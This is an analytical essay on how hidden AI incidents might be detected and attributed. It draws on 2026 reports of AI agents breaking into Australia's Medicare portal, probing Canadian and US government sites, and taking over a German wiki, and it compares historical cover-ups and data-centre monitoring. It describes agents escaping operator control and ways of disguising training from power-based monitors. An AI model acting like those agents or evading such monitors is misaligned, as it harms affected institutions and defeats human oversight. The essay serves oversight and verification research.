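# Hidden AI incidents and the evidence that could force a government to admit them

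## What a concealed AI incident is and what evidence of one must do

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or loss of an AI system causes serious harm, or in which the system escapes its operator's control. It is concealed if those responsible know about it and do not tell the people or states it affected. Governments have hidden other kinds of technical disasters, and outsiders have sometimes exposed them with evidence the government could not contain. In 1986, Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had admitted to an accident. It is an open question whether a concealed AI incident would leave comparable evidence. The answer matters most to outsiders who suspect an incident, such as analysts, journalists or treaty inspectors.

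No government appears to have admitted to hiding an AI incident of its own, so the nearest evidence comes from companies. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their AI systems took unauthorised actions during training or testing. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga gives that count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and puts the true number at over 80. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the developers learned what their systems had been doing only afterwards. These cases are good evidence of how people find AI activity and trace it to a company, but not of how a government behaves when the incident is its own.

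### Agents, weights, compute and logs

Most of the 2026 cases involved agents, which are AI models that take actions on computers by themselves over many steps. For example, an agent asked about public spending on medicines searches the web, opens pages, writes and runs small programs, and decides after each result what to try next. Developers run many agents at once during training and testing, so a fault in one set-up can make hundreds of them do the same unwanted thing.

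The model behind an agent is a file of numbers, called the model weights. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever has the file can run the model. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner's model works as before. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then run these open-weight models unobserved.

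Training and running AI models takes compute, or processing capacity, and the leading models need an enormous amount. SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The hardware for this fills large buildings and draws a great deal of power, so it is the only part of an AI project physically large enough for outsiders to see.

Logs are the records computers keep of connections, commands and accounts. When AI agents break into someone else's system, they leave two sets. The agents' operator holds one, which can cover every step they took and the reasoning they wrote out along the way. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The system's owner holds the other set, a plainer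 list of who connected, when, and with what request. The operator's logs are far more useful for explaining what happened, but an operator who wants to conceal the event controls them.

### What counts as an incident

Official definitions differ on whether anyone has to get hurt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, requires actual harm. According to *Name it to tame it*, it defines an AI incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard". SB 53 is narrower on the two events that matter most here. It counts a theft of weights or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" under those headings only if it results in death or bodily injury.

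In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), coined the term "SI control incident" (SI for "super intelligence") for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. The definition, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives it, does not require harm. The agencies also drew a useful contrast with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, whereas here the AI system is the source. But their definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The widest proposal, in Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would count any event that weakens a claim in the developer's own written case that its system poses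 no threat to national security.

Hidden incidents are harder to identify if the definition of an incident requires harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten documented incidents against eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. They argue that existing rules mostly wait for confirmed harm, even where the developer may see that model weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them. That is a good reason to count an escape from control as an incident in itself, whether it involves a runaway agent or a copied file of weights.

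A state might hide a loss of control of AI agents, a kind of incident that the 2026 disclosures have made familiar. According to Hindustan Times, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. One example would be agents from a government laboratory that got onto the open internet and that nobody could recall. A state might also hide a theft or leak of model weights, which is less conspicuous. A spy, an employee or an agent could copy the file, and the government would have a motive to stay silent because an announcement would tell every rival what had got out.

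In a harmful deployment, by contrast, the system may be doing roughly what its operators wanted, as when a benefits agency's model wrongly cuts off payments. Such harm can be what Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition", which continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear start and no single event to isolate. A ministry could hide a standing condition simply by never counting the cases.

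Another category is failed military and intelligence systems, such as a targeting model that picks out the wrong people. Reporting rules barely cover these failures. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to a case of military AI targeting, it was excluded by the second criterion, which defers to the exclusions in existing law. Those exclusions are broad. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government. A state is therefore least likely to have a legal duty to report the events it has most reason to hide.

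### Who is hiding it, and from whom

A company may hide an event from a government. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. OpenAI had spotted the activity in August and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Whether this was concealment or slow checking is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI knew about the activity for some weeks before the government did. The government is a natural ally for an investigator in such a case, because it has legal powers over the company and little reason to protect it once it finds out.

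A government may also hide a company's incident. The Australian government kept the Medicare news to itself for two weeks, until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. The delay had a fair explanation, since officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing two days before the announcement, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Still, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries" in Canberra, and a government with a national champion to protect could wait much longer. In such cases, at least two organisations know about the incident, and their interests differ.

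The third possibility is that a government hides its own incident. That government owns the logs, employs the witnesses and runs the agencies that would normally investigate. Nothing made public in 2026 shows how such a case unfolds.

### Four steps that people run together

A concealed AI incident comes out in four steps, and a case can stop at any of them. First, someone other than those responsible must detect the event. Second, someone must attribute it by tracing responsibility from the machine to the operator to the state. Third, someone must make it public. Fourth, a government must acknowledge it by stating publicly that the event happened and that the government was responsible.

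No Australian agency detected the Medicare break-in. The agent got in on 18 June, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. KBIA's report gives 18 July, but TechRadar's count of 84 days from breach to notification fits only the June date. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Australia might still not know about the breach.

The AI research firm Transluce found 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada in the records of a Portuguese web archive. Some looked like crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, made on 28 May and 9 June. The tactics matched those of agents that Transluce had earlier traced to OpenAI, but Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the firm said it could not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI. Transluce published its findings anyway, so an incident can become public before anyone has established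 who was responsible.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language wiki, and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials knew the agents were the company's and kept the incident secret for weeks, according to Reuters' sources, whose account appears in Alaska Native News' *‘Things Are Getting Even More Insane’*. The public found out because the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, came across the activity while searching the web for misbehaving AI. OpenAI denies that this was hacking and that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

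The AI cases only approximate the last step, acknowledgment by the state responsible. Transluce said in September that OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's website. OpenAI confirmed two other incidents at US agencies but said it was still investigating this one, and the department did not immediately respond to The Daily Beast. The claim was public and had not yet been admitted, but it accused a company rather than a state. Albanese's announcement is not strictly an acknowledgment either, because Australia was the victim. An example of a state refusing to admit responsibility has to come from outside AI, such as the Soviet anthrax leak of 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the outbreak, which killed 68 people within six weeks according to the figure Ortega cites.

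### Public, attributable and vivid

Evidence that could get a concealed incident acknowledged probably needs three properties. It should be public, meaning that outsiders can obtain and check it without permission from whoever is hiding the event. It should be attributable, meaning that it points to one responsible party and does not fit several others equally well. And it should be vivid enough that people without expertise understand what happened.

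These three tests are a rough guide, not an established theory. They come from a handful of historical cases, in all of which the truth eventually got out. Disasters that governments hid successfully are missing from the sample, so nobody can check whether some of them left public, attributable and vivid evidence that made no difference. Evidence that passes all three tests still does not oblige a government to say anything. The tests are mainly useful for identifying where a given trace (anything an incident leaves behind that somebody could in principle find) is weak.

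The Canadian requests pass the first test, since the Portuguese archive is a free online service. They only partly pass on attribution, because they show only a resemblance. They fail on vividness, because 899 lines of web requests mean nothing to most people. The Medicare case was also hard to make vivid, but Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, managed it with a metaphor. He said the data had been sitting behind a fence, not a very high one, and the agent "scaled the fence". The metaphor worked because the government and OpenAI agreed on the facts. It is much harder for an outsider to make a metaphor work for an event that a government denies.

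A trace can also be a signature, meaning that it is distinctive enough for an outsider to tell what kind of event took place. A signature helps with attribution but does not settle it. Transluce thought the Canadian traffic looked like the work of AI agents, but it remained unclear whose agents they were.

### An invented case

Scoring traces against one fixed case is more informative than scoring them in the abstract. In this case, a national laboratory runs a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The laboratory loses control of 1,200 agents for five days, during which they enter the network of one foreign company. A copy of the model weights may have left the laboratory. The government does not tell its public, the company or the state where the company is based.

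The official definitions cover this case poorly. If nobody instructed the agents, it is plainly an SI control incident, but the American guidance that uses the term is voluntary. Under the OECD definition, somebody would first have to show harm, perhaps to the company's property. SB 53's provisions on stolen weights and loss of control would not apply even if a private developer had been running the agents, because nobody has died or been injured. In the EU, a system built only for national security would be exempt from the AI Act.

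This is also a case of a government hiding its own event, so an investigator cannot get the laboratory's logs. The remaining sources are the physical data centre, the foreign company's logs, anything the agents wrote on public websites, the weights if somebody starts to use them, any damage that turns up later, and the people on duty during those five days. Each source can pass, partly pass or fail each of the three tests. The company's logs look like the best place to start, if the company has noticed anything and is willing to share what it finds.

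## The standard set by Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk and the ruthenium cloud

Three accidents in the Soviet Union and Russia show what good evidence looks like and how much it can achieve. Moscow admitted the Chernobyl reactor accident within three days, but 13 years passed before a Russian president blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium crossed Europe. Researchers had excellent measurements from 29 countries, yet almost three years later no government had accepted responsibility.

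### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl accident began at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986). Contaminated air reached Sweden on Sunday, and radiation rose at some of the country's 25 permanent monitoring stations, but nobody raised the alarm until Monday. At about 7:30 that morning, a detector at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, north of Stockholm, picked up radiation on an employee's shoes, according to the Kyiv Post. Managers could not find the source, and after about an hour they began evacuating about 800 people.

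The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the gate monitors at Forsmark went off as workers left the plant after crossing open ground, while radiation inside the reactor buildings and from the chimney stacks was normal. Other accounts say the workers were arriving. The institute heard of the alarm at about 10 a.m. Soon afterwards it learned of abnormal readings at a research centre 200 km down the coast, then of others from Finland and Denmark, and by then a leak at Forsmark looked unlikely.

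At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of sensitive air samplers built to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its staff analysed the filter they had just taken from the Stockholm station. Reactors and bombs leave different mixtures of isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass. Caesium-134, for example, builds up over months in reactor fuel, while a bomb makes hardly any. (Swedish ground measurements later found 0.6 units of it for every unit of caesium-137.) The staff concluded from several isotope ratios that a reactor accident had happened somewhere.

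Swedish scientists used wind data to narrow down the source. Every morning the Swedish weather service sent the defence institute the calculated backward paths of the air reaching its stations. Monday's air had come to Stockholm from Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. That excluded every Swedish reactor and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. The defence institute reported this at about 1 p.m., five and a half hours after the alarm. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion first fell, wrongly, on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

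Others could repeat the work. Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the weather service, told the Kyiv Post that he learned of the readings from the lunchtime news and calculated for himself that the source was in the south-western Soviet Union. That afternoon, air force jets collected samples over the Baltic, partly to rule out a fallen reactor-powered satellite.

A Soviet newsreader read out a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. Moscow time (7 p.m. in Sweden), eleven and a half hours after the Forsmark alarm and nearly 68 hours after the accident. The statement, which Time printed in full, named the Chernobyl power station and said that "one of the reactors was damaged". It gave no cause or radiation figures and did not mention other countries.

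### What made Moscow speak

The timing suggests that Sweden forced the admission, as many accounts say. The Option Space, a newsletter that examines whether disasters lead to international agreements, says Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure. *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened* makes the unconfirmed claim that the Soviets admitted the accident when Sweden threatened to make a formal request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If that is true, the Swedish evidence was decisive.

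Notes from a Politburo meeting on 28 April complicate the story. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, resolved that day to "prepare and publish an announcement for the press", according to the National Security Archive. In the part of the notes that RNA News reposted, Alexander Yakovlev said that the sooner they made an announcement the better. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. He expected foreigners to detect the cloud, but he had the Americans in mind rather than the Swedes, so his argument for openness would have held even for someone who had never heard of Forsmark.

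The Los Angeles Times (1986) attributes the reversal of the no-news policy to other pressures, namely strong Western criticism and rumours spreading inside the country. Mass evacuations had begun 36 hours after the accident and would have been hard to hide from the people being moved. An unnamed Soviet source told the newspaper that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to announce details at once but that a majority of the Politburo decided otherwise. This account deserves some caution because it flatters the sitting leader. Still, it is compatible with the notes if the members agreed to announce something but disagreed about how much. Andrei Gromyko, for example, wanted wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic.

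The fallout probably explains why Moscow spoke on Monday evening rather than a week later, but it had much less effect on what Moscow said. The next morning, Vorotnikov wrote in his diary (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*), the leaders heard that the reactor was practically destroyed and that over a hundred people were in hospital with high doses. According to The Option Space, the full extent of the damage came out only on 25 August. Swedish filters could show that a reactor had failed, but not how many people were ill or why the reactor had failed.

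### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people that was closed to foreigners, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is the best account of what happened, and it shows why the false explanation lasted. It was partly based on fact, since sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax, which had been present in the region since before 1917. The public health campaign also matched the story. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and checkpoints on the roads from the south confiscated and burned it.

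US agencies said a military laboratory had released spores by accident. Outsiders had no good way to tell which explanation was right, because the evidence was inside the country and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat theory in the United States, citing 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly intestinal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors attended and found the theory plausible but in need of more evidence.

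The official story lost political support before anyone disproved it scientifically. From 1990 the Russian press carried interviews with local doctors who doubted it. Late in 1991 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, ordered an inquiry as president of Russia. In May 1992, five months after the Soviet Union dissolved, a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". This was a weak acknowledgment, because he gave no details and the chairman of his own committee on chemical and biological disarmament then cast doubt on the claim. The chairman promised another investigation, but its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published in November 1994.

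Meselson's team began work in the city in June 1992, so its evidence cannot have prompted Yeltsin's remark, but it did establish the source of the outbreak. The team had to reconstruct the missing records from whatever the KGB had not taken or had since released. It obtained a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, and checked the names against gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. It also interviewed relatives of 43 of the dead. The interviewers did not know how they would be received, but the families were welcoming, Meselson told Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*.

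The team used the interviews to find out where each victim had been during the day. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace the team knew, 57 had spent their days in a strip about 4 km long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Five of the victims were reservists from elsewhere who had attended classes at an army base in the strip. A diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, which gave the team the earliest date the reservists could have been exposed there.

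The team then looked at wind readings from the city's airport, obtained from an archive in Boulder, Colorado. Between the reservists' arrival and the first known illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It did so for most of that day, and rarely again that month. The six villages where livestock had died lay on the same line, up to 50 km away. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims were in a straight line downwind of a laboratory.

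One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill next to the compound than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered it with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. Between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud also widens, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4, and cases several kilometres away are not surprising. The team estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

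The map could not show how the spores got out. Outsiders relied on the account of Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of the Soviet biological weapons programme, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced by nuclear fission. Within days 27 other European countries had detected it too, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The levels were the highest for that isotope in Europe since Chernobyl but too low to endanger the public. The Milan laboratory belongs to a network that European laboratories set up after Chernobyl to share such readings.

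Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, assembled 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of material deposited on the ground. They concluded that the cloud came from a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, possibly Mayak, which belongs to the Russian state corporation Rosatom. Romania's data were particularly useful because its stations took readings several times a day, while most others in Europe took them weekly. They showed that Romania's high readings came from a short-lived cloud passing through the country from east to west.

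The samples also indicated the kind of accident. A damaged reactor releases many isotopes, as Chernobyl did, but the ruthenium arrived almost alone, which suggested that it came from a plant that had already separated it from other materials. The samples also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 days for ruthenium-106. In two years the first falls to about one part in 400,000 of its original amount and the second only to about a quarter, so the ratio between them shows how long ago the fuel left its reactor. This fuel had left only a year and a half to two years earlier. Reprocessing plants usually wait at least four years, and more often ten, before they process spent fuel.

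Mayak had a plausible reason to hurry. It had agreed to make an intensely radioactive cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, and cerium-144 decays so fast that the source had to be made from recently spent fuel. The organisers cancelled the experiment in February 2018 because Mayak could not deliver the source.

Military work at Mayak remained a possible source of the ruthenium until Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined its stable isotopes. Fuel for making weapons plutonium spends only a short time in the reactor, so nearly all its ruthenium comes from splitting uranium. Power-station fuel stays in much longer, until more than half the fissions are of plutonium, which yields heavier ruthenium. The ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna matched used fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian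 reactor, fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses.

Russia consistently denied that it was the source of the ruthenium, although its officials sometimes departed from that position. In November 2017 the federal weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the normal level near Mayak, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Is the Source of Radioactive Cloud Over Europe* (2017). The service then said the levels were harmless and it would not look for a culprit, according to Bellona's *French reporters fined for trying to track Mayak's ruthenium leak* (2018). In December a senior Mayak official took what Bellona (2017) called "a small step toward admitting" that the ruthenium could have come from the plant, but Rosatom did not do the same.

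Rosatom's commission accepted that the ruthenium had arrived without other radioactive material but said this ruled out a reprocessing plant, because such plants do not produce pure ruthenium, as Michigan Public (2017) reported. Another Russian suggestion was that a satellite carrying a radioactive battery had burned up. That should have produced higher concentrations at altitude, but researchers found the reverse, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*.

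The Russian Academy of Sciences convened a second commission, which met twice in 2018. All its foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed, so the commission reached no clear conclusion. Its chairman, Leonid Bolshov, told Physics Today that he agreed with the data in the 2019 study but not with its conclusions. He pointed to soil samples from around Mayak that showed little contamination. This is the best argument on the Russian side, though a French group tested eight soil samples from near the plant and found significant ruthenium in one, taken on the cloud's likely path. The evidence as a whole points strongly to Mayak, but Bolshov's position shows that a government can keep denying what the measurements mean without disputing any of them.

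The cloud was also easy to ignore. It made nobody ill, as far as is known, and no country had to evacuate anyone. A French nuclear safety official thought the accident would rate 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-level scale, on which the US accident at Three Mile Island was a 5. The public could have learned from a rating how serious the release was, but the IAEA assigns none until the country where the event happened reports it. Russia had signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident but reported nothing. According to Hopp and colleagues, no country had assumed responsibility as of June 2020.

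### What the physical evidence supplied

Sweden learned about Chernobyl from fallout that crossed its border, without needing a defector, a leaked document or a visa. Even an enormous disaster can leave outsiders with very little evidence if its traces stay inside the country. Sverdlovsk's spores came down within about 50 km, and outsiders argued about them for over a decade. In 1957, an explosion at Mayak contaminated almost 9,000 square miles, far from any foreign instrument. Soviet officials kept it secret for decades, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear facility denies playing any role in that big radioactive cloud* (2017).

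A government cannot retrieve a cloud once it has spread. The KGB could take the hospital files in Sverdlovsk, but not the gravestones there or the weather readings in Colorado. Physical samples can also become more informative with time, as scientists develop new tests. A filter in Vienna collected dust in 2017 for routine monitoring, and in 2020 the stable ruthenium isotopes in that dust settled whether the release came from weapons work.

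Whoever holds the readings must also be free to publish them. On the same Monday as the Forsmark alarm, staff at a weather station in Mikołajki, Poland, detected the Chernobyl cloud and told Warsaw immediately. Poland's communist authorities did not inform the public for many hours, according to Polskie Radio. In the hypothetical case of the runaway laboratory agents, the foreign company could easily withhold its logs too, since it may have its own reasons to stay quiet about a break-in.

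Finally, experts could infer the type of event and sometimes its date from the isotopes, and its location from the wind. Often they could identify only a region, not a building. Investigators could narrow the southern Urals down to Mayak because the world has few reprocessing plants. Fainter traces can leave the source uncertain. When Nordic stations detected tiny amounts of several isotopes in June 2020, Rofer (2020) judged that the data supported only a guess about their origin. Even the iodine-131 was ambiguous, because vets use it to treat cats with thyroid disease.

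Physical evidence of this quality was not enough to get an admission about the ruthenium. It was not strictly necessary either, since Yeltsin blamed the military for Sverdlovsk two years before the study came out. At Chernobyl, the Soviet government also faced an ongoing catastrophe, with evacuees at home and frightened neighbours abroad.

The table scores the evidence outsiders had before each government admitted responsibility or, for the ruthenium cloud, by June 2020. The last two rows cover Korean Air Lines 007, an airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983, and Ukraine International Airlines 752, an airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020.

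| Event | Public? | Attributable? | Vivid? | Did the government admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes: several countries measured the fallout | Yes to the country, within hours; the plant was one of five candidates | Yes: an alarm and evacuation at a Swedish plant | Yes, after nearly 68 hours, in four sentences |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No: the KGB held the records | No: tainted meat remained a plausible rival | Partly: the deaths were easy to grasp, but so was the false story | Partly: a president's remark after 13 years, which an official then doubted |
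| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Yes: 29 countries contributed readings | Largely: the southern Urals, most likely Mayak | No: harmless levels and no known victims | No, as of June 2020 |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Partly: governments held the radio recordings and chose to release them | Yes: a Soviet pilot's own voice | Yes | Yes, within a week |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Yes: bystanders' videos circulated online | Yes: a missile near Tehran | Yes | Yes, after three days |

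## Watching data centres from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use, even though it releases nothing like a radioactive cloud. Outsiders can look for one with satellite photographs, thermal images, electricity records, chip tracking, and signals or cyber intelligence. These methods can show that a site exists and is running, but they seldom show what its chips are computing, which someone investigating a loss of control would need to know.

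### What each method shows

Satellite photographs are the easiest evidence to get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better can show a large flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. These images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so outsiders can buy them and check each other's readings. Analysts compare images taken over months or years, and in two case studies they found that company announcements did not match activity on the ground. This method works well for tracking construction, but a five-day incident could begin and end between two images and might not change anything outdoors.

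The chips are indoors, so analysts estimate computing capacity from the equipment outside. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such estimates for the largest AI data centres, using satellite images and building permits. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half its model's estimate. It also expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts (MW).

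*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. A site of that size can run roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing. It needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd beside such a small building, but a 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The laboratory in the invented case draws 100 times the 10 MW limit, so its existence would not be secret.

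Thermal infrared images show how warm surfaces are. They can help establish whether a site is running, because the heat leaving it roughly equals the power going in. Like photographs, each image shows a site at only one moment. The images also cannot distinguish an AI data centre from a cryptocurrency mine that gives off the same heat. Little published evidence shows how precisely they measure a site's activity, and they would not work at some sites. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), thermal detection of a sunken data centre would probably work only if the data centre was operating in very shallow or calm water.

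Electricity records are closer to a continuous measurement. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's load stays high. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares AI training, at an hourly scale, to a large and fairly steady industrial customer. The load from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) varies randomly with the requests. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that an observer needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. A government hiding an incident at its own laboratory could tell the utility to refuse. If the laboratory generates its own power, the utility may have no useful record.

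Chip tracking starts with the supply chain, which depends on unusually few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. At roughly 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip, a secret site as large as the laboratory's would need nearly all of those. Smaller sites would be much easier to supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

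Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could count chips on site and leave cameras behind, or check locations remotely by timing how quickly chips respond to servers around the world. Inspectors could repeat the remote check as often as they liked, but it would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with. Either way, the register would record where the chips were but not what work they were doing.

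Signals and cyber intelligence could reveal the incident itself. An intelligence agency could monitor a laboratory continuously, and might intercept a worried call between staff or already have access to the laboratory's network. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that this approach has ample precedent and may be feasible without the other state's consent, but that its effectiveness is unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site would have to be to escape this kind of surveillance.

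The main drawback for an outside investigator is that the agency would keep its findings to itself. As with the Korean Air Lines recordings, a government would have to decide that publication was worth the harm to its sources. Baker and colleagues also note that third parties find intelligence hard to verify. A journalist might hear of an intercept but have no way to check it.

### Telling training from other work

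Some researchers have also tried to use a chip's power use to work out what kind of computing it is doing. This is possible because power use rises and falls in a regular cycle during training. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results and update the model, then begin again, about once a second in a large run. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

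The published experiments are impressive, but most of the sensors were very close to the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second readings from the chips themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing), their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised cases, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also depends on accurate data from the operator's own machines, which is a poor assumption if the operator has something to hide.

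An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of a single GPU and made five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to the classifier. When they disguised training as inference, a classifier built to detect other disguises still caught at least 99% of three kinds. It caught only 48–88% of a fourth kind, but adding another rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. However, somebody has to enter the building to attach the probe.

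A different approach is to record a chip's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared, then raise an alarm when the current no longer matches the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one GPU. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If a million chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, however, inspectors would face more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need some way to combine the readings. An operator who corrupts the original recording can also make the check fail without any alarm.

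A meter on the whole site's power supply would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined how well one might work. Its method follows the training rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

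These results come from simulated power data, so they are predictions about real sites. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. Readings from an ordinary electricity bill or an hourly record would be far too infrequent. None of the four experiments shows that anyone could classify the work from a satellite or from outside the fence.

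### Agents inside an authorised run

All this work is meant to find undeclared computing. A state that builds a secret data centre needs land, chips and power, which outsiders can look for. If it secretly trains a model at a known site, the site's pattern of power use may change. Agents that misbehave during an authorised run may not produce any of these signs, because they use chips and electricity that the operator has already allocated to them.

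Most of the 2026 cases were of this kind, so a perfect workload classifier would have correctly labelled the work as training or inference. The June and July alerts went off inside OpenAI, where staff had access to information about the agents' actions as well as their power use.

The invented case shows how small the physical effect could be. If each of the 1,200 runaway agents keeps 1.5 kW of equipment busy, together they draw 1.8 MW, or 0.18% of the load on a 1,000 MW site. The 1.5 kW figure is probably too high, since a leading chip needs about 1 kW and can serve several agents at once.

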